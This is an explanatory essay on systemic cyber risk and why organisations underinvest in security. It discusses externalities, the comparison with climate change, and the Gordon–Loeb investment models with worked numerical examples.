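# Why Organisations Underinvest in Cybersecurity: Systemic Risk, the Climate Comparison and AI-Driven Attacks

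## What systemic cyber risk is and what it means to underinvest

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that one failure or attack harms many organisations at once, through technology they share or through their links to each other. Most cyber incidents are smaller, such as when a criminal gets into one company's computers and the damage stays mostly with that company and its customers. A few have spread much further. *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a 2022 Carnegie Endowment primer by Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, reports that in 2017 the WannaCry attack compromised more than 230,000 computers within a day, and that NotPetya, destructive software that reached international corporations through a Ukrainian tax program, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Economists and officials often say that organisations underinvest in defence against such events. They may mean that organisations misjudge their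 own interests, or that organisations judge those interests well but leave other people to bear the losses.

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or procedures that an attacker could use. An exploit is malicious code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that fixes one. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the vendor does not yet know about. As the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) uses the term, a vulnerability is no longer a zero-day once a patch exists. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks the use of computers or files until the victim pays. A data breach is the release of private or sensitive information into an insecure place. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from the NCSC, New Zealand's cyber security agency, includes accidental releases as well as thefts.

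### Common-cause failure and cascade

Specialists have not agreed on a definition of systemic cyber risk, and the definition used affects which past events count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks at threats to national functions such as the water supply and elections. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, looks at incidents in finance that could damage the wider economy. Many insurers call a cyber risk systemic when they cannot insure it. Forscey and colleagues give the example of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel distributor. CISA might well call it systemic, but a financial regulator or an insurer might not, because the fuel disruption was brief, markets remained stable and insurers paid out little. A definition based on many victims and a single source is broader than any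 of these and does not specify how large the harm must be.

Harm can reach many organisations by two main routes. In a common-cause failure, they all fail because they rely on the same flawed or attacked product. In a cascade, harm passes from one organisation to the next through supply, payment or network links. Forscey and colleagues call the first "contagion" and the second a "chain reaction", which is a little confusing because contagion ordinarily means spread from one victim to the next. In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, a RAND study, Welburn and Strong (2021) make the same distinction and add a third category, independent failures, which involve neither a shared product nor a link between organisations.

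The Log4j flaw is an example of common-cause risk. Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of software packages. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the program. Somebody else made the flaw public before Apache had a patch ready for general use, so defenders had to try to protect their systems before attackers exploited it. Banks and hospitals were exposed because they used software containing the same flaw, without one having to infect another. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the flaw affected virtually every networked organisation.

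At Colonial Pipeline, the harm spread along a supply chain instead. After ransomware hit the company, it shut down pipelines that supplied the US East Coast, disrupting surface transport. Welburn and Strong estimate the cost of such cascades with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. This lets them estimate how a stoppage at one firm leads to missing supplies and lost sales elsewhere. In slides posted by Columbia SIPA (2023), a school of public policy, Welburn describes a model that ranks the top 1,000 firms by how much a shock to each would damage the whole economy. Many firms in many sectors were "too interconnected to fail", a condition that people had associated mainly with banks. Most of the disruptions in the model have not happened.

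The two routes can combine when a flaw in a product that several critical suppliers use starts several cascades at once. They differ in who is best placed to prevent the harm. In a cascade, the organisation at the head of the chain could defend itself better, while those downstream can do little except hold stocks or find a second supplier. The party best placed to prevent a common-cause failure is often the maker of the product. Log4j's makers were a group of volunteers with few resources, whose work benefited thousands of firms. Users could limit their exposure, mostly by knowing where they ran the program and being able to update it quickly.

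### Slow accumulation, sudden damage

Both kinds of failure draw on weaknesses that build up unnoticed for years. These include the security backlog, which is the stock of known and unknown flaws, outdated systems and postponed fixes that an organisation carries from year to year. The Log4j team accepted the feature that contained the flaw in 2013, eight years before Alibaba reported it. Anthropic withheld its AI model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability. The model found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than a million automated test runs had missed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that two flaws that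 became known in October 2026 had been in PHP for over a decade. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites with a known server-side language.

Other flaws stay in use long after they are widely known. Developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 40 million of those downloads still contained the 2021 flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Sonatype also found that a safer version was available for about 95% of the vulnerable components developers downloaded. The company runs the repository behind these counts and sells security tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Also, not every download ends up in a working system that an attacker can reach.

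One part of the backlog is stronger evidence of neglect than the other. A user cannot patch a flaw that nobody has found, so an old undiscovered bug proves little about the organisations that ran the software, though it may prove more about those that wrote it. A fix that an organisation has ignored for four years is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because fixing takes work and carries risk. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that this kind of effort delayed other important work, including the repair of other vulnerabilities, and that installing an update risked disrupting operations.

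Dependence on shared products is also hard to see as it grows. A firm that adopts a common cloud service or a free software library gets something cheaper or better than it could build alone, but no firm's accounts record the added concentration. Log4j had no customer list, so even its maintainers could not say who was exposed. Companies also often have commercial or legal reasons to keep these dependencies private. Baker and Lee (2026) tried to measure them for about 5,000 financial institutions and their suppliers in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple are among the suppliers that contribute most to the vulnerability of the US financial system. The top contributors are also, roughly, the suppliers with the most recorded flaws.

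Damage from cyber attacks comes quickly, and a calm year is weak evidence of how much risk has built up. Resilience, a company that insures firms against cyber attacks, reports in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) that known vulnerabilities accounted for 7.0% of incurred losses in its claims data so far in 2026, down from 25% in the second half of 2024. Its clients may be patching better, or attackers may equally have happened to use other ways in.

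Accumulation does not make a catastrophe certain either. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in systems for a decade or longer, but found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. It added that nobody collects reliable figures on exploitation. In 2022, Forscey and colleagues judged that no cyber event had come close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, but they thought a national or global catastrophe would eventually occur.

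### Expected loss and whose cost it is

Whether an organisation spends too little depends on what it stands to lose. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs $1 million and a 0.1% chance of one that costs $200 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 plus $200,000, or $300,000 a year. Two thirds of that comes from the larger incident, which nobody at the company will probably ever see.

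An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. Suppose the large incident would also cost the company's customers and suppliers $2 billion. Their expected loss is $2 million a year, and the company leaves all of it out of its own calculation. The Colonial Pipeline incident was similar. Most of the losses fell downstream of the company, and Forscey and colleagues judged that those losses were probably uninsured.

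Leave the small incidents aside and write *z* for yearly spending on defence, *p(z)* for the probability of the large incident at that level of spending, *L* for the organisation's own loss and *H* for the loss to everyone else. The private optimum is the spending that minimises the organisation's total cost:

*z + p(z)L*

The social optimum minimises everyone's total cost:

*z + p(z)(L + H)*

At the private optimum, one more dollar of defence saves the organisation one dollar of expected loss, so it has no reason to spend more. That dollar also saves other people *H/L* dollars, or ten dollars in the example, so the social optimum is higher. This holds for defence that stops attacks, but spending that only diverts attackers to other organisations saves those organisations nothing and may increase their losses.

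Now offer the company a measure that halves the chance of the large incident. It would save the company $100,000 a year in expected loss and everyone else $1 million. If the measure costs $60,000 a year and the company turns it down, the company has made a mistake at its own expense. If it costs $500,000, the company is right by its own lights to refuse, and everyone taken together is $600,000 a year worse off. At $2 million the measure isn't worth buying on anyone's account, and the flaw it would have fixed can reasonably stay in the backlog. (All this counts expected cost only. A company that a $200 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay more to avoid it.)

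### Two claims in one phrase

"Organisations underinvest" can therefore mean that they spend less than their private optimum because their leaders misjudge the risk or how much defence would reduce it. It can also mean that they spend about the right amount for themselves but too little for everyone else. Both problems can affect the same organisation. Misjudgement can also offset the second problem, as when a frightened board overestimates its own losses and happens to spend close to the social optimum.

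Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between the claims. Adrian and colleagues say that private incentives may differ from the socially optimal level of security. Baker and Lee model the difference. In their model, each firm chooses its defences according to a weight, ψ, which reflects how much harm it expects from a successful attack. The firm's vulnerability is proportional to *c*/ψ, where *c* is the unit cost of defence. Its contribution to the vulnerability of the system is proportional to (*c*/ψ) × *F*, where *F* is the firm's importance to the financial system. If the firm takes its full importance into account, ψ equals *F* and its contribution depends only on the cost of defence. If the firm is ten times as important to the system as it allows for, it contributes ten times as much vulnerability as it would if it took its full importance into account.

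The model shows what follows from the gap between ψ and *F*, but it does not provide evidence that the gap exists. Baker and Lee assume that it does, calling the existence of externalities "self-evident", and suggest incomplete information, misaligned incentives and limited resources as reasons. A firm with poor information may misjudge its own losses as well as other people's, while a firm with misaligned incentives may understand both perfectly.

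Researchers could look for misjudgement by comparing leaders' estimates of their own risk with loss records, and by identifying measures that would pay for themselves but that organisations still do not take. Some of the skipped updates in Sonatype's figures may be such measures, but confirming this would require knowing what each update would have cost and how much loss it would have prevented for the firm that skipped it. A cleaner test is to give leaders better information without changing their costs or liabilities. If they then spend more, they had probably been misjudging their own interest.

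Testing the externality claim requires measuring how much of the harm from an incident falls on anyone other than the organisation that could have prevented it. If nearly all the harm falls on that organisation, the claim fails, however careless the organisation was. Changes in law or contract also provide evidence. If an organisation spends more on security after becoming liable for harm to others, without learning anything new about the risk, the increase suggests that it had not been counting that harm when deciding how much to spend.

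High or rising spending refutes neither claim, because both are about the gap between spending and an optimum that changes. In Baker and Lee's model, firms that attackers target more heavily defend themselves more, but their defences still fall short of what the system needs while ψ is below *F*. If attacks become cheaper to mount, a security budget can double while the shortfall grows. Some spending also results from earlier neglect. The hours organisations spent searching for Log4j in their own systems count as security work, but a good inventory would have saved many of those hours.

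Low spending is equally weak evidence that an organisation underinvests, because the organisation may have little to lose and little harm to pass on to others. A severe breach does not prove underinvestment either, because the hypothetical company could still lose $200 million after buying every measure worth buying.

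## The comparison with climate change: where it holds and where it fails

Climate change is the textbook case of a harm that many people cause together and few have good reason to prevent alone. Some writers reason about cyber risk in the same way. They argue, roughly, that a very large number of parties each add a little to a shared risk, save money by doing so and bear only a small part of the harm. The risk builds up over years, the harm arrives after the people responsible have moved on, and the worst outcomes are rare and enormous. On this view, the parties will do too little if left to themselves, and the longer they wait, the more it will cost.

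The externality alone is enough to conclude that the parties do too little. Concluding that waiting makes things worse also requires that the risk accumulates and that late action costs more than early action. The first conclusion fits cyber risk much better than the second.

### Many contributors, unequal shares

Shackelford's law review article *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks* (2016) treats both as collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party does better in the short run by leaving the effort to others. Billions of people affect the atmosphere, and more than three billion were online when he wrote. He argues that in both cases the benefits spread widely while the harms often fall on a few. Warming hurts the poorest countries most, and cyber attacks cost a small number of countries a great deal while others become havens for criminals.

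The number of contributors is a weaker basis for the comparison than it looks. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas a flaw in a widely used software library matters far more than one in a school's website. A few suppliers and volunteer projects account for much of the shared cyber risk, so a small group could reduce it substantially, which no small group of ordinary emitters could do for the climate. The evidence that harm is concentrated in a few countries is also thin. Shackelford cites a figure that the United States, China and Germany together have nearly 40% of global cybercrime, but that was roughly their share of the world economy.

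A bigger difference is that an organisation that invests in defence gets some of the benefit itself. In the earlier example, the company would bear $200 million of a $2.2 billion incident, or one eleventh. A company that cuts its emissions gets almost none of the benefit of the warming it prevents. The measures that stop small incidents, which hurt mainly the victim, often help against large ones too. So organisations will defend themselves a good deal even without cooperation, and the externality explains a shortfall in security investment rather than general neglect.

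Shackelford proposes polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities share the work instead of one central body. National regulators, trade groups, technical bodies and international agreements each govern the part of the problem they can reach, and they adjust to one another. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate partly works this way, since each country sets its own pledge within a common system of reporting. In cybersecurity, Shackelford points to a voluntary framework of good practices that a US standards agency published in 2014, and to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a treaty that lets members opt out of particular provisions. He prefers many authorities because rival powers take a long time to agree on a global treaty, and countries that stay out can enjoy the benefits anyway.

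The idea draws heavily on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as forests and irrigation water. Her eight principles call for clear boundaries, costs in proportion to benefits, a say for users in the rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions, cheap ways to settle disputes, the right to organise, and nested layers of authority. Shackelford concedes that Ostrom designed them mainly for small resources. The monitoring principle transfers worst to cybersecurity. Farmers can see who is taking too much water, but a company can't easily see how well its suppliers patch their software. Governments also struggle to monitor one another, because the equipment and know-how for attacks are widespread and have legitimate uses. Shackelford also acknowledges that overlapping authorities can end in gridlock.

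He has little evidence that the approach works. The data on internet governance are too sparse for a proper comparison, so he argues instead that present laws are better than none, which hardly anyone would dispute. His reasoning is also incomplete, because adding authorities closes the shortfall only if at least one of them can make a company pay for the harm it causes others or require defences it would not choose for itself.

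### The tragedy of the horizon

In *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a speech to insurers, Carney (2015), then governor of the Bank of England, argued that the catastrophic effects of climate change will come after the planning periods of most people who could prevent them. Central banks look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, financial stability authorities look about a decade ahead, and credit ratings typically cover three to five years. The cost falls on future generations, and the present one has no direct incentive to avoid it. Carney warned that it may be too late by the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability.

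Closing a security hole lowers the risk from the day of the repair, whereas the climate benefit of a cut in emissions comes mostly decades later. A chief executive who runs the hypothetical company for six years faces about a 0.6% chance that the $200 million incident will happen in that time. They can expect to leave before it does, but only because the incident is rare, since it could happen in any of those years. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, also treated the threat as near-term in an August 2026 letter urging collective action against AI-driven attacks. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, reported the letter as a warning that time was running out.

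The horizon does matter for projects that take long to pay off. Suppose that replacing an old system costs $1 million and then reduces the company's expected loss by $100,000 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, the company gains a net $1 million. An executive who counts only the next six years sees $600,000 of benefit and rejects the project. Spending can therefore also fall below the private optimum because the executive's interests differ from the organisation's, even when everyone judges the risk correctly and losses to outsiders are left out of the calculation.

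The same company's later owners and managers bear the consequences, and their interests are easier to represent than those of future generations. A board can write long-term security goals into an executive's contract, and investors can value a company less if they can tell that it neglects its systems. Carney's phrase therefore fits some decisions about old technology, but it's a poor general explanation of why organisations underspend.

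### Stocks that drain and stocks that don't

Carney's warning about acting too late depends on the fact that emissions accumulate. Total emissions over time largely determine how far the planet warms, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a century. A year of lower emissions slows the build-up without reversing it. Each year of delay uses up more of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit within a given temperature limit, so later cuts have to be steeper.

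The security backlog is a stock too, but people can drain it. Write *B* for the number of open flaws, *n* for the new ones that arrive each year and *r* for the share of open flaws that the organisation fixes in a year. Next year's backlog is:

*B − rB + n*

The backlog, *B*, levels off at *n/r*, where the number of flaws fixed each year, *rB*, equals the number of new ones, *n*. With 100 new flaws a year and half the open ones fixed, that level is 200. If the organisation raises *r* to 80%, the backlog falls to 140 after one year and 128 after two, close to its new level of 125. A determined effort could still clear most of the large backlog left by ten years of neglect, but no comparable clean-up of carbon dioxide is possible at present.

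The calculation makes the defenders' position look slightly better than it is. It doesn't account for undiscovered flaws, for makers that may have stopped issuing patches, or for the fact that one serious flaw can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. New flaws also keep appearing, so an organisation that reduces its efforts soon loses what it gained.

Dependence on shared products is more like carbon in the atmosphere, because it is slow to reverse. A bank that has built its systems around one cloud provider can't remove that dependence with a patch, and moving to another provider may take years. Bateman and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that better defences at individual organisations have coincided with a greater danger of system-wide events, because many sectors now rely on the same technology. If they are right, the case for acting early is stronger for this dependence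 than for unpatched software. But a determined buyer or regulator could reverse it within years rather than centuries.

### Whether the worst case should decide

Climate economists have argued for years about how much weight to give very unlikely disasters. The dispute concerns heavy-tailed losses, in which very rare, very large events make up much of the expected loss. (The economists use the term "fat tails" and define it more strictly, as probabilities that fall more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.) Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that such events can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

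Weitzman argues that past data, though good evidence about common outcomes, are poor evidence about extreme ones because these have hardly ever happened. An estimate that accounts for this uncertainty must therefore give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for gases that warming itself would release. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

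The argument also depends on how badly people would suffer. Weitzman used a standard formula in which each further loss of consumption hurts more than the one before, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm can then grow faster than its probability shrinks, which makes the expected harm infinite and implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger. He called this result the dismal theorem. An analyst can avoid it by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose.

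Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail is not enough. In his simplified version, *c* is consumption, and the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *c* to the power *k*, so a smaller *k* means a heavier tail. The value that people place on consumption is:

*U(c) = c<sup>1−α</sup> / (1 − α)*

where *α*, which is above 1, measures their aversion to risk. Multiplying probability by value and adding up all the way to zero gives a finite total only if:

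*k + 2 − α > 0*

The total is finite with *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5, but infinite with *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5. The theorem therefore applies only if the tail is extremely heavy or aversion to risk is extreme.

Nordhaus then looked for such a tail in falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that severe declines were fairly common, but not heavy-tailed enough for the theorem to apply. He also took ice-core records to suggest an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He concluded that "no loaded gun" had turned up so far, though he thought extreme events could still matter a great deal. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Past recessions are questionable evidence about unprecedented warming, so Nordhaus's data don't settle the matter for climate.

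The theorem looks much less threatening for cyber risk, because it depends on potential losses having no plausible ceiling. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published a scenario with losses of $3.5 trillion over five years, which is under 1% of world output for the period. That would be terrible, but it would leave consumption far above zero. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, but that is a different danger from an attack on companies' networks. He thought none of these other catastrophes was as critical as climate change, a judgment he based on what he called little more than raw intuition.

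The remaining possibility is a milder condition that Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, in which rare events change the best decision but adding still rarer ones eventually makes little difference. He illustrates the test with planners deciding how far from a fault people may build. They first count only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then add rarer ones to see whether the distance changes. If the hypothetical company likewise ignores anything rarer than once a century, its expected loss appears to be $100,000 a year instead of $300,000, and it turns down the $60,000 measure that would have saved it $100,000. A heavy tail can therefore cause underinvestment even when the expected loss is far from infinite. Loss records are needed to judge whether real cyber losses have such a tail.

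Two further points bear on who should pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so bankruptcy limits its loss and leaves the rest to creditors, customers and suppliers. Nordhaus observes that a possible disaster should influence policy only where policy can do something about it. A company's own patching may do little about the failure of a product that everyone uses, but tested backups and a second supplier may do more.

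### An adversary, and no thermometer

Attackers look for whatever defenders have left open, whereas the sea doesn't change its behaviour in response to a sea wall. This makes past losses a weaker basis for forecasts. A type of attack can become rare because defenders have stopped it or because criminals have found something more profitable. Some of the benefit of a defence may also be temporary, as attackers find a way round it. Shackelford concludes that rules need to change along with the threat, and prefers evolving industry practice to heavy-handed regulation. That preference doesn't quite follow, since a regulator can also update its rules, and an industry can be slow to change practices that suit it.

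Having an adversary helps in one respect, because governments can arrest, sanction or deter people. For example, the United States charged three Europeans over Gozi, a virus used to steal millions of dollars. Attackers' own interests probably also limit the damage in most cases, since a criminal who wants ransom needs victims who can still pay, and a state may fear retaliation. But these interests offer no protection against an attacker who wants destruction or one who loses control of the software.

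Climate policy also has a measure of the problem, which cyber risk lacks. Carney could cite an underlying warming trend of two-tenths of a degree per decade since the 1970s. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, complains that the cyber field lacks "a reliable scorekeeper", whereas two large reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) keep databases of natural disasters going back half a century. His own list of cyber catastrophes records past losses, so it is closer to a record of storm damage than to a temperature reading. Without a measure of the accumulated risk, nobody can set the equivalent of a carbon budget or tell whether a policy has worked.

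### Hurricanes and reversible damage

Johansmeyer's larger claim is that cyber catastrophes will stay less costly than natural ones. By his count, natural disasters cost nearly 14 times as much over roughly the last quarter-century. He attributes the difference to how easily people can reverse cyber damage. When Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, 1.1 million people lost power for more than a week, and the storm destroyed over 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, each of which crews had to reach and replace. The 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to about 230,000 people for up to six hours. A cyber attack can cross more borders than a storm, but repairs need fewer people in fewer places, which he thinks naturally limits the cost. He therefore does not find the $3.5 trillion scenario credible, and thinks it hasty for the US government to consider a backstop, a promise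 to cover part of the losses from a catastrophic attack.

Johansmeyer works in reinsurance, but it isn't obvious which way that would bias him, since the industry profits both from fear of a risk and from confidence that it can bear the risk. He has held the same view since. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and judged it highly improbable that a cyber attack would cut power to tens of millions of people. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he counted four events in 16 months, with combined damage of $5.7 billion, and took them as evidence that such events may be growing more frequent but remain manageable.

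The best reply accepts the historical record but questions whether losses have a ceiling. The loss from an incident can be treated as the number of organisations affected, times the loss per organisation per day, times the number of days until recovery. Reversibility limits only the number of days. A common-cause failure increases the number of organisations affected, and it can also lengthen recovery because they all need the same specialists and the same supplier at once. The money for recovery can run short too. Johansmeyer (2025) himself writes in *Bad decisions have consequences* that reversing attacks relies on insurance capital, and that climate change could therefore undermine cyber security.

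Reversibility also depends on what an attack damages. People can restore software from a copy, but they can't restore a destroyed transformer or a dead patient that way, or make stolen medical records private again. Bateman and colleagues warn that the potential for catastrophe grows as medical care and transport go online, and that the worst events can already cause injury or death. The quarter-century of mostly reversible damage came from systems with fewer links to such services. Weitzman's point about experience applies most strongly here, because a short record can't rule out an event larger than any in it.

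None of this is a reason to expect a cyber event on the scale of the worst natural disasters. Johansmeyer's evidence makes quick recovery the sensible default, and anyone who forecasts trillions in losses needs to explain what would keep systems down for so long. But it is too strong to say that recovery will always be quick. His comparison also doesn't settle whether organisations underinvest, because they can spend too little even on a risk that costs a fourteenth as much as natural disasters.

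### Which conclusions carry over

Despite all these differences, there is still a case for making organisations count harm to others, though the differences affect how strong it is and which tools are available. A government can tax carbon because emissions can be measured in equivalent tonnes. Insecurity has no such unit, so governments mostly have to require particular practices or make organisations liable after an incident. The argument for a worldwide agreement is also weaker for cybersecurity than for climate change. One country's emission cuts do little for its own climate, but a country that makes software suppliers fix their products protects its own users at once, and foreign buyers of the same products may benefit too.

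The argument "act now or it will be too late" mostly doesn't apply to cybersecurity. Organisations can learn from a moderate incident and repair a great deal within a year or two, whereas Weitzman describes lags of several centuries in the climate's response. The exceptions are dependence on a few suppliers and equipment that stays in service for decades, such as power station controls, because a poor choice today is expensive to undo.

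Ordinary air pollution may be a better environmental comparison than climate change, though some writers prefer to compare cyber insecurity with infectious disease. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares it with the smoke of the 1950s and 1960s, when it made sense for each American company not to spend money on cleaning up, the country as a whole suffered, and the federal government decided it had to regulate. Unlike greenhouse gases, smoke clears soon after a factory stops producing it, and a national government can deal with much of it alone. The comparison is still imperfect, because inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney, while cyber insecurity is harder to measure, and because attackers try to get around defences.

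## Models of one organisation deciding how much to spend

The private optimum depends on how quickly defence reduces the probability of an incident, and the formula *z + p(z)L* is compatible with almost any budget until we specify that rate. Most economists start from the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which uses a few assumptions about the returns to defence to derive a surprisingly low ceiling on what a company should spend.

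### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider a company that protects one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period. They multiply the cost of a breach by the probability that somebody attempts one and call the result *L*, because the company can't change either number. If the company spends nothing more on defence, an attempt succeeds with probability *v*, and the expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z*, the probability of success falls to *S(z, v)*. The net benefit of the spending is the fall in expected loss minus the cost:

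*[v − S(z, v)]L − z*

Maximising this is the same as minimising *z + S(z, v)L*, so *S* does the work that *p(z)* did earlier.

Gordon and Loeb assume that *S* equals *v* when the company spends nothing, and that each further dollar lowers *S* by less than the dollar before. Enough money can bring *S* as close to zero as the company likes, though never quite to zero. As before, the last dollar of the best budget, *z∗*, saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

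*−S<sub>z</sub>(z∗, v)L = 1*

Here *S<sub>z</sub>* is the change in *S* from one more dollar of spending. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

So a large expected loss doesn't by itself justify a large budget, since the benefit depends on how much of the loss each dollar removes. In one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb study, *S = v<sup>αz+1</sup>*, where *α* measures how productive the spending is, very weak systems are too expensive to improve. With *α* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, defence is worth buying only if *v* lies between about 10% and 70%. An organisation could then have a sound financial reason to leave its most outdated system alone. The cryptographer Jan Willemson argues in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the formula in that form can't describe any real threat, because an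 attack on a system with *v* = 1 remains certain to succeed however much the company spends.

### Where the 37% ceiling comes from

The best-known result is that *z∗* is always below *vL/e*, where *e* is about 2.718, so the company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved this only for their two families of functions and left open whether it held for every function that met their assumptions. The other family is *S = v/(1 + αz)<sup>β</sup>*, and when *β* is 1 the limit is lower, at 25% of the expected loss.

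Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, identified a condition that is enough to produce the ceiling. Each further dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. (Mathematicians call such a function log-convex.) The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best budget. The last dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains, and under Lelarge's condition every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working back from *R* to the original expected loss gives:

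*vL ≥ R e<sup>z∗/R</sup>*

Writing *y* for *z∗/R* and rearranging gives:

*z∗ ≤ vL × y e<sup>−y</sup>*

The quantity *y e<sup>−y</sup>* reaches its maximum, 1/*e*, when *y* is 1. A company at this ceiling therefore spends the same amount on defence as it still expects to lose.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. Suppose a company can buy several independent protections, each of which stops some share of the attacks that get past the others. If it buys the best value first, each further dollar stops a smaller share. Baryshnikov's *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012) also proves the ceiling for a wide class of functions. Both proofs add conditions because the original assumptions alone aren't enough.

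Willemson had shown this six years earlier. By his account Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, but with functions that departed a long way from the original model, such as a logistic curve, on which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), stayed closer to it. He used the function:

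*S = v(1 − z/b)<sup>k</sup>*

where *b* is the amount that removes the risk entirely. The best budget can then reach a share of expected loss equal to *((k − 1)/k)<sup>k−1</sup>*. That share approaches 50% as *k* falls towards 2, and Willemson explains how to adjust the far end of the curve so that it meets every one of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. If one drops a technical requirement about smoothness, *k* can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%.

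A company with ten old machines comes close to this last case. If each machine accounts for $500,000 of expected loss and costs $450,000 to replace, replacing all ten is as worthwhile as replacing one, and the company should spend $4.5 million to remove an expected loss of $5 million. The 37% ceiling suits a company that adds one filter behind another, but it can be far too low for one that is replacing a fixed number of bad machines.

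The best budget can also exceed the Gordon–Loeb ceiling when the attacker responds to incentives. If defence makes an attack unprofitable, the attacker may give up, so a budget just too small to deter the attack can be worth much less than a slightly larger one. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker and finds that the defender's best budget jumps between nothing and everything as initial vulnerability changes. In this model, the defender may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, and the Gordon–Loeb budget is too small over a broad range of vulnerabilities.

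### An example with and without outsiders

Take a simple case in millions of dollars, with *S = v/(1 + z)*, *v* = 0.5 and *L* = 10. The expected loss without new spending is 5. At the best budget the last dollar saves a dollar:

*5 / (1 + z)² = 1*

This gives *z* = √5 − 1, or about $1.24 million, just under 25% of the expected loss. The probability of a breach falls from 50% to about 22%, and the company's total cost (defence plus the remaining expected loss) falls from $5 million to about $3.47 million.

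Suppose that the breach would also cost outsiders $10 million. The company's own calculation doesn't change, but the total expected loss is now $10 million, and the socially optimal spending is √10 − 1, or about $2.16 million. If the company spent that much, it would be about $270,000 worse off, while outsiders would expect to lose about $655,000 less. Together, they would gain about $380,000.

Socially optimal spending rises much more slowly than the harm, because each additional dollar reduces risk by less. If outsiders stood to lose $100 million instead of $10 million, the total harm would be eleven times the company's own, but the social optimum would be $6.4 million, only about five times the private optimum. A very large externality can therefore cause a fairly modest shortfall in spending, though that shortfall may still leave outsiders with large avoidable losses.

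Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, add externalities to the original model in a similar way. They replace *L* with the total loss, *L + H*, where *H* is again the loss to everyone else. For the same families of functions the ceiling on socially optimal spending becomes:

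*v(L + H) / e*

In the example, the ceiling doubles from $1.84 million to $3.68 million, while the optimum rises by only about $930,000. The ceiling is the most that a company could justify spending. A company can spend less than that and still spend enough, so a higher ceiling is not a measure of underinvestment.

The harm to outsiders also has to exclude whatever the law already makes the company pay. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) used legal cases to estimate roughly how large the external losses are and how much of them the legal system makes companies pay. If courts made the company in the example pay half of the outsiders' losses, it would choose to spend $1.74 million, closing a little over half of the shortfall.

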